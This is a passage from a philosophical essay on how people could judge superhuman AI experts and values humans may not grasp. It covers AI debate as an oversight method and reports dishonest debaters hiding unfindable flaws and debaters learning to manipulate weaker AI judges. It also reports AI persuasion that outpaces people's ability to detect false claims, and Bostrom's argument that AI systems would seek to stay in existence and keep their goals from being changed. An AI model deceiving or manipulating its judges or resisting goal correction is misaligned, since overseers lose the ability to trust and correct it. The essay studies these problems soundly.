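Goldman traces the question to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other, and she lacks the time or ability to become an expert herself. He defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject, far more than most people do, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing his claims with their own opinions, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that she can rely on.

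Goldman disagrees with the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. A novice may not have the experts' reasons, but she may have her own reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and how good his eyesight is.

Goldman considers five sources of evidence:

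1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. the number of other experts who agree with each of them
3. other people's assessments of their expertise, including formal qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Each of these could help someone choose between two doctors, but they are less useful when the expert is a machine that reasons better than any human.

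### When the expert is a machine

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so she can seldom judge them directly, but she can watch how the dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model can reply fluently to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not it is right, so neither sign is strong evidence that its claims are true.

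The number of experts who agree matters only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an adviser is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. When she says yes, the odds that the answer is yes go up by a factor of four (80 divided by 20). If a second, equally reliable adviser independently says yes, the odds go up by another factor of four, to sixteen times the original odds. But if the second adviser just repeats the first, the total factor is still four. Goldman shows that agreement also adds no evidence when it comes from someone who is just as likely to follow the first adviser when she is wrong as when she is right.

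Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A sensible person who chose her guru carefully may be an exception, since her choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Copies of a machine never chose to agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't provide this kind of evidence. A thousand copies that give the same answer may all be making the same mistake. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much the same text. When Artiles and colleagues asked Claude and Gemini for new ideas, the two models proposed some identical combinations of research techniques.

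Qualifications depend on examiners who know the subject. Established doctors can examine new ones, but no person could examine the best work of a machine that had surpassed all human experts. Other machines might be able to, but people would then need a reason to trust those machines.

Interests are easier to find out about, at least for people and companies. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can ask what a machine's developer stands to gain from its answer. But the machine may also have tendencies that nobody intended. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that when nobody knows the right answer, training is likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to the people supervising it.

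Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice may later be able to check a statement that she can't check now. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be one, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that he has special knowledge. Luck is an even less likely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands.

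A machine can build a track record much faster than a person, because people can ask it thousands of questions a day. But the record covers only questions whose answers people eventually learn, and it supports the machine's other answers only if its skill carries over to them. There is good reason to doubt that it always will. Developers can correct a model's mistakes in mathematics and programming precisely, because a computer can check the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments, developers rely largely on ratings by experts or other models. A model might therefore learn to give correct answers in mathematics and programming but merely convincing ones in these other areas.

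People could partly test whether a model's skill carries over to new kinds of questions by keeping one checkable kind out of its training. For example, they could train it on mathematics and programming, then ask it to predict the results of unpublished biology experiments. Success in several unrelated fields would suggest a general ability to find the truth. It would be weaker evidence about questions that nobody can ever check, because the tests couldn't include any.

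### Convincing arguments

The way a mathematical argument was written used to give readers some clue to its quality. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He thinks an AI's answers will always look convincing, right or wrong. A formal check can make up for this in mathematics, but not in most other subjects.

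Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how convincing AI can be in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

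| Human persuaders | Average change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

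Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

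People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Over the following months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The experiments were mostly about policy questions with no agreed answer, so they don't show how often an AI could talk people out of a true belief. They do show that speed and fluency can change people's minds, and that people can't rely on their own sense of whether they are hearing the truth. Each participant heard only one side, and an opponent with the same speed and knowledge might have pointed out the false claims.

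### Setting one machine against another

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They hoped defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and a judge has time to check 50. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the false one. But an opponent who knows which step is false can name it, and then she needs to check only that one. He has a reason to name it, because he wins if he is right. If he is bluffing, she will find out when she checks the step he named.

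The debaters don't have to write out the whole argument. One claims that all 1,000 steps are correct, and the other says which half contains a mistake. They keep halving the disputed part and reach a single step after ten rounds, because ten halvings are enough for up to 1,024 steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a long computer program. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result, then that the fault is in a library the function uses, and finally that the program runs on a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge can check the version number without understanding the program.

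Debate could let people judge arguments that are too long for anyone to check in full. It is less useful when a step depends on a concept the judge doesn't have. The debaters would first have to replace that step with steps the judge understands, and there may be no short way to do that.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The opponent in this example knows where the mistake is. Irving and colleagues assumed in their mathematical version of debate that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so either could find any mistake. When Barnes and Christiano tried debate in 2020 with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater could find.

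Prime numbers illustrate this. Quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime by picking some number X and asserting that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, she would have to find a factor, which may be far beyond any computer. If the dishonest debater divides either claim into smaller ranges, the honest debater faces the same problem again. A judge who checks a few ranges will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

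Barnes and Christiano think that debaters could deal with this trick, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But Barnes and Christiano could construct similar arguments for every physics question they studied, and these were much harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a claim that helps defend his answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such choices, several of his claims are probably false, but nobody knows which.

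They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single mistake, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes. Suppose an argument of 1,000 steps would fail only if at least 100 were false. If it did fail, a judge who checked 50 steps at random would have more than a 99% chance of finding a false one, without needing an opponent to tell her where to look.

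Their explanation of why honest arguments can also be long is especially relevant to unfamiliar concepts. An expert may know an answer through concepts that make the reasoning short and that she trusts from long experience. To convince a layperson, she must replace those concepts with a much longer chain of simpler steps. Because she never used that chain herself, she may not notice a mistake in it. A machine with concepts people lack could likewise know the answer but be unable to produce an explanation that either side could reliably check.

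Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by asking the opponent only for probabilities. One machine, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim. A human judge settles the last and smallest question. The prover earns points by correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities, so it gains nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

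For example, suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither machine can identify the false one. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the whole argument. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate will be wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep the prover's gains small without needing vastly more computing power than the prover has.

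An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every smaller question that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that the prover is wrong about any one of the smaller claims. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4, so a 1% doubt about each study produces at most a 4% doubt about that claim. If a conclusion needs all of ten smaller claims to be true, ρ is 10, and a 1% doubt about each can produce a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The method saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims.

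If a true conclusion has no stable argument, the estimator can defeat it by casting a little doubt on many of the claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They expect most arguments in science and law to be stable, since these usually combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. A surprising insight that depended on one delicate chain of reasoning would be more likely to fail. The method's guarantee depends on a difficult proof. In an earlier version, a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three members of the team later found and corrected.

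### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate had worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Without hidden evidence, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

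Carro and colleagues gave neither debater any hidden evidence. They chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics and recruited 507 people as judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table also shows results for some weaker AI judges that were not told what to believe.

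| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement of 16.3 points among individual people was statistically significant, but they began below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points if the debate had only made them forget their beliefs and guess. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debate, and with so few people the true figure could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%. For the same reason, the difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could be due to chance. The result for voting groups is more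 encouraging, and it came from combining separate judgements. Groups that discussed the debate did no better after the discussion than before it.

Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma became significantly worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also put AI judges in panels of seven, after instructing some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6%. In panels that mixed several models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. This fits Goldman's warning about counting opinions that are not independent.

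Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, using a critic that was free to agree with the proposed answer. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs that did not improve, the judge was more likely to summarise an objection without checking it. Further rounds of argument after a single good criticism added almost nothing.

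Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and both studies used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Debaters may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge.

### What is left for philosophy

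In philosophy, researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy, because they have no agreed answers to compare her judgements with. No future event will show who was right about free will. A machine could therefore be much better than people at philosophy without having a track record that proves it.

Debate can at least show people what a philosophical disagreement depends on. McGinn's argument that people can't understand how the brain produces consciousness is short, and people can check its logic without a machine. A good opponent would challenge his premise that people could form the necessary concept only by introspection or by reasoning from observations of the brain. The judge would see that the conclusion depends on this premise, but more debate wouldn't lead to a fact she could look up, so she would have to decide for herself how plausible the premise is.

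People can also have the same machine defend the opposite conclusion. If its cases for and against free will are equally convincing, they learn very little from finding either one convincing. If one case is clearly weaker, that is some evidence against it, but the machine may have more practice with the other side because more philosophers have written in its favour.

A few philosophical questions have become at least partly scientific, and a model's answers to them could provide a limited track record. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1800 and ask it about Kant's view that people must represent space as following Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees. If the model gave good reasons to doubt this view, it would have anticipated something that mathematicians and physicists learned later. But the questions that science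 has helped to settle may be unlike the ones it has not, so skill at answering the first kind may not carry over to the second.

Without a track record, nobody can say how much a machine's endorsement of a claim should count. Suppose a person thinks a philosophical claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a machine would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The machine's endorsement should raise her estimate only to about 27%. If the 60% were instead 10%, her estimate should rise to about 69%. In physics she could check past cases to see which of those two rates was closer, but in philosophy she would mostly be guessing.

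Nagel's nine-year-olds would be in the same position if they met human adults. They could never understand general relativity, but after watching the adults predict eclipses and land spacecraft, they would be right to trust them about physics. They would have much less reason to trust an adult who claimed to have solved the problem of free will, even if he had, or one who told them that something they enjoyed was wrong. In the moral case, they might also doubt that there was any truth for him to know.

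## Deciding whether there are values humans cannot represent

Someone who says that another mind has values beyond human reach might mean that it wants something people find pointless, such as the largest possible number of paperclips. She might instead mean that it judges actions using concepts people lack, so people can't tell what it is praising or condemning. Or she might mean that some things are good, perhaps even good for people, though no human can appreciate them. Philosophers have made a strong case that minds could have goals people find pointless. It is much less clear whether there are evaluative concepts people couldn't acquire, or goods they couldn't appreciate.

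### Pointless goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* for the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. These skills are as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing a disease, so an extremely intelligent machine could care only about counting sand.

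Bostrom expects extraterrestrials to be less strange than this, because creatures that evolved would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring. A machine need not care about any of them. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

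The main objection comes from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist may argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the moral truths, and that nobody can fully understand that an action is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. If both claims are true, no machine could become extremely intelligent and still care only about sand.

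The philosopher David Hume would have rejected this argument, because he thought beliefs never lead anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire to count sand could outweigh them. The machine might also never acquire those beliefs, because understanding moral truths may take some ability other than prediction and planning.

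A realist could object that Bostrom's argument succeeds only because he defines intelligence narrowly. A mind that understood all of physics but nothing about right and wrong would be missing something important. But it could still count sand extremely well. To outwit people who tried to stop it, it would need to know what they believed about right and wrong, but not whether they were correct. The objection may show that such a mind would not be fully rational, but Bostrom never claims that it would be.

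Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, doubts that a mind with bizarre values must be making a mistake. She is a constructivist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that truths about what people should do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the facts.

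*Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) illustrates Street's view with a woman called Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. If Laura cares about endangered species, she is making a mistake by her own standards. But if a version of the Roman emperor Caligula wanted to torture people for fun, knew all the relevant facts, and had no other values that counted against it, then on Street's view he would be correct to think he had a reason to torture people. Other people might still have excellent reasons to stop him.

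Street calls characters like this ideally coherent eccentrics. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined another, a man who cares about his future in the normal way except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this was plainly irrational. In 2009 Street defended a version of the man, whom she called Indy, by describing his life in detail. Every Tuesday Indy becomes detached from his pain, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals, which makes his preference look less strange.

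*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, objects that pain on Tuesdays may not be as bad for Indy. Chappell tests this by having Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, caused by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character. Street could still deny that the second choice is irrational, but the test shows that a story meant to describe alien values can easily turn out to describe ordinary ones.

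Most people seem to find it easier to accept moral differences when the other party is very unlike them. In a 2011 study, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described pairs of individuals who disagreed about a moral question, and asked participants whether at least one of them must be wrong. Participants were much less likely to say so if one of the pair was an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to make more pentagons. Hopster sums up such findings by saying that people tend to be absolutists about moral differences between human cultures but relativists about differences between humans and extraterrestrials.

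Realists and constructivists disagree about whether an eccentric is mistaken, but both can say exactly what he wants. The same is true of a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A child can understand that goal, even though the machine's plans for achieving it might be far too complicated for anyone to follow.

Bostrom briefly mentions a possibility that comes closer to a value people can't represent. A machine might be so unlike a human mind that nothing in it worked the way beliefs and desires do in people. It could still steer the world towards particular outcomes, and people might find it hard to say what those outcomes had in common.

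### Another community's "ought"

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about communities that use moral words differently. They based it on one by Hilary Putnam, in which people on a planet called Twin Earth use "water" for a clear liquid that isn't H₂O. Most philosophers agree that their word means something different from ours. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and a local says "No, it isn't", each is right about their own liquid, so they don't really disagree.

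On Horgan and Timmons's planet, Moral Twin Earth, people use the words "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another. But they apply these words according to strict rules, while people on Earth are assumed to apply them according to an action's consequences. Suppose a visitor from Earth says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a local says it is wrong. In this case they do seem to disagree.

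Horgan and Timmons were arguing against realists who thought "right" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, much as "water" refers to the liquid in their lakes. On that theory, the visitor and the local would be talking about different properties and could both be correct. If they really disagree, a moral word's role in people's decisions must matter more to its meaning than these realists allowed.

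In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund considers what would follow if another community had an alternative normative concept, one that guides its members' actions as "ought" guides ours but applies to different things. If their word for it were "dought", it could be true both that we ought to kill one person to save five and that we dought not to.

We cannot settle which of the two concepts is better by asking which one people should go by, because "should" is one of our words. In our sense of it, people may well be required to go by "ought", but in the other community's sense, people dought to go by "dought". Each community's answer can be true in its own terms. A realist who thinks that reality itself favours one way of acting seems to need some further fact, and Eklund finds it very difficult to say what that fact could be.

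He examines one way out, which is that a word's role in guiding action might determine what it refers to. "Ought" and "dought" have the same role, so they would apply to the same actions, and at least one community would be wrong about which actions those are. The apparent disagreement on Moral Twin Earth gives this idea some support. But its defenders would have to explain how a role could settle what a word refers to when two communities consistently apply it to different actions. The disagreement can also be explained without assuming that a word's role determines what it refers to. Two friends who want to go to different restaurants disagree about what to do, even if neither has said anything false.

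If some fact makes one concept the right one, people may be unable to state it, because any statement of it would use one of the concepts in dispute. The other community would have the same problem, so this would not be a weakness specific to human minds. The concept of "dought" may be easy to learn. An anthropologist could find out which actions the locals apply it to, and predict what they will say about new ones, without using it to decide what to do herself.

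She might not always succeed. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that outsiders may be unable to tell how a community would apply an evaluative concept to new cases unless they can at least imagine sharing its concerns. Puns, pratfalls and solemn people with hiccups have little in common except that people find them funny. A creature with no sense of humour might study thousands of examples and still be unable to predict what else people would find funny. People might likewise be unable to predict how a concept based on some alien concern would apply to new cases.

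It is uncertain how common such concepts are, because a creature without a sense of humour could use statistics to get better at predicting laughter. It may still lack the concept, like the colour-blind man who picks out red objects with his wife's help.

Davidson's work suggests a limit to how alien another being's values could be. His argument about untranslatable languages has a counterpart for desires, because an interpreter has to work out what a being believes and what it wants at the same time. If a man walks into a lake, he may want to cool down, or he may think the lake is a road and want to get home. The interpreter can choose between these explanations only by assuming he wants things that make some sense to her. If a being's aims were wholly unintelligible to her, she would have no reason to think it had any.

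But people could understand most of what a being did and still have no concept for its final goal. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and preventing others from changing their goals, because these would help them achieve almost any final goal. If a machine protected its power supply, people could recognise that it was pursuing something. Davidson might insist that people must share a being's ends as well as its means before they can understand it, but the shared means would already be good evidence that it had some end.

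### Goods that people cannot appreciate

Humans might also be missing things worth having. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) compares people with chimpanzees, which can't understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships. He thinks people may be just as unable to understand what life would be like for "posthumans", beings with much greater capacities, and that some of their ways of living could be extremely valuable.

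The difficulty he has in mind is like that of picturing a sphere in 200 dimensions, which mathematicians can describe but nobody can visualise. He doesn't assume that posthumans would have concepts that human language couldn't express. The difficulty would make people psychologically closed to some goods, but not necessarily representationally closed to them. People might have a correct description of a posthuman pleasure and be unable to see why anyone would care about it.

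Bostrom uses a theory from the philosopher David Lewis to explain how something could be a value for people even if no human is able to want it. Lewis held that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may want a cigarette but wish that he didn't. As Bostrom states the theory, something is a value for a person if and only if she would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

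Suppose a man has been unable to smell anything since birth and has no wish to. If he would want to enjoy the smell of rain once he was fully acquainted with it, then on Lewis's theory the smell is already a value for him. People could have other values now that they would appreciate only with better senses or greater intelligence. Bostrom stresses that exploring these values would not require people to give up the ones they already appreciate, because the unfamiliar values would also be their own.

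Lewis's theory allows for values that people can't appreciate, but it doesn't show that there are any. It also becomes harder to apply when appreciating a value would require a larger change in the person. The man without a sense of smell can come to know the smell of rain and otherwise remain much the same. Someone who wanted to appreciate a posthuman art form might need a very different mind, and she might love the art form after one series of improvements but be bored by it after another. Applying the theory would then require a reason to think that one of these future selves was thinking more clearly than the other.

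Bostrom accepts that a posthuman might be so different from the original human that they were not the same person. The posthuman's approval would then show what was good for the posthuman, but not what had been good for the human all along. He replies that many improvements would be less drastic. Education, for example, can transform someone's intellectual life, and nobody thinks it makes her a different person.

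*Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (Vaccari, 2019) rejects Bostrom's broader argument that posthuman life would be better than human life. One reason for caution is that the comparison with chimpanzees applies equally to bad things. A mind with new senses and emotions might be capable of kinds of misery that people can't imagine. Individuals often miss goods that others enjoy, so it is reasonable to suspect that the whole species misses some goods and is also spared some evils.

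### When a goal outlives its model of the world

A mind can also lose the ability to represent a value that it already has. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an artificial agent whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. The agent has learned classical physics and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell how well any situation meets its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains.

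He tested a possible solution on a very simple world. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. People can see at once that it should probably go to the new right end, but the agent needs a rule to reach that conclusion.

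De Blanc's rule works out how likely each new place is to correspond to each of the old ones, and uses those probabilities to average the old values:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

Here U₀(r) is the value of an old place r, and φ(r | s) is the probability that the new place s corresponds to it. Multiplying the two for each of the four old places and adding up the products gives U₁(s), the value of the new place. A program finds the probabilities that bring the two models' predictions as close together as possible, both for what the agent will see and for where each move will take it.

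In the best solution the program found, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one. The second and fourth places correspond to the old second and third, and the middle place is about equally likely to correspond to either of those. The new right end therefore gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which is what most people would want.

Suppose instead that the agent's goal were to stand in the second place from the left. With the same probabilities, the new second place would get a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent's designer might think the middle place was worth nothing. The rule produces a definite answer, but the two models contain no information about which answer the designer would prefer.

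De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and it would take far too much computation for large ones. He suggests that studying how people reinterpret their own values could help. *Ontological crisis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals such as doing God's will may stop making sense to her, and she has to rebuild her values around a new view of the world. One former believer might keep giving to charity but stop praying, while another might keep the rituals for the sake of the community.

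A machine goes through an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and has to translate its goal into the new model's terms. This could leave people with a machine whose values they can't represent, even if they chose its original goal. De Blanc notes that a programmer can assign values to a model's states by hand only if she understands the model. If no human could understand the new model, people might be unable to say what the translated goal was, even if the original was as simple as keeping a room warm. They could check that the machine kept ordinary rooms warm, but they couldn't tell what it would do in situations that the old model had never covered.

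### The values that language models express

Researchers have begun to measure the values of language models, which are the nonhuman minds whose values are easiest to study, if they are minds at all. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in short sentences. They checked whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking, which is impossible if, for example, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models were more consistent, but some of their preferences were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States.

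Most people would reject this value, but they can easily understand it. It is also uncertain how deeply the models held such preferences, because a model that has to choose between two outcomes will appear to prefer one even if it has no settled view.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model name the values that Anthropic's model Claude expressed in about 308,000 ordinary conversations with people. The list had 3,307 entries, and the most common were familiar ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Later in 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues used this list to write dilemmas that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 of these dilemmas.

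None of these methods could have revealed a value that people have no words for. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the outcomes in ordinary language, and Huang and colleagues asked for the name of each value, so their results have the same bias as concept searches that start from human labels.

Researchers could look for unnamed values by measuring how much of a model's behaviour the familiar values fail to explain. Suppose a model makes the same choice in 95% of dilemmas however researchers phrase them, but all the values on the list together predict only 80% of its choices. Something besides these values and chance must be influencing many of the remaining choices. It might be a common human value that the list left out, or a dull habit such as favouring the option that mentions a number. If nobody could identify it, researchers could use the tests already described for unexplained patterns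 in a network, such as checking whether people can learn to predict the model's choices from examples.

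## Deciding whether to adopt an unfamiliar value

People have to judge a new value by the values they already hold, so they may disapprove of a change that they would later be glad of. Suppose a young man believes that anyone who ignores an insult is a coward. He suspects that if he moved to a town where people laugh insults off, he would come to agree with them. He now thinks this change would make him a worse person, but afterwards he would think it had freed him from a foolish idea.

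His later approval would not show that the change was good. If he joined a violent gang instead, he might come to despise his old self as weak. A change of values that a person or society would not endorse on reflection is usually called value drift. The young man wants to know whether a change would be drift or insight, but neither his present self nor his later self is a neutral judge. Nobody knows whether there are values that people could never represent, but this difficulty arises with any value a person has not yet lived by.

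### Choices that change the chooser

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, a summary of her book on life-changing choices, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to turn someone into a vampire. Every vampire the person consults recommends it, including an old friend, but the friend says nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one. Their advice is hard to assess because becoming vampires may have changed what they want, in which case they might recommend it whether or not it was good for the people they used to be.

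Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes their core preferences or their idea of who they are. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit usually does only the first. Having a first child often does both, and Paul thinks emigrating or joining the military can too.

Such experiences are a problem for the standard account of rational choice. On that account, a person estimates how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, then picks the option with the best average result. But someone deciding whether to become a vampire doesn't know how good that outcome would be if he cares about what the life would be like. He also has to decide whether to judge it by his present preferences or by the ones he would have as a vampire.

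Some philosophers think people can know more beforehand than Paul allows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their replies. Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from what babysitting is like and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul answers Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have gone through the transformation. The replies also seem weakest for the most radical changes, such as gaining a new sense, and an alien value could be at least as far from anything people have experienced.

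Statistics about other people are less useful than they seem. In an example from Moss, half of those who give birth say the experience was miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural say so. Someone who might decline one can't conclude that her own chance of a miraculous experience is 50%. With an unfamiliar value, nobody would know which differences between people mattered, and the first people to try it would probably be unusual.

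Transformative experiences can also change people for better or worse. *Transformative Experiences* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2025) points out that war makes some people kinder and others more callous. In her book, Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That may be a good enough reason for someone deciding about their own life, but it is a poor reason to impose an irreversible change on everyone else.

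### Growing into a value

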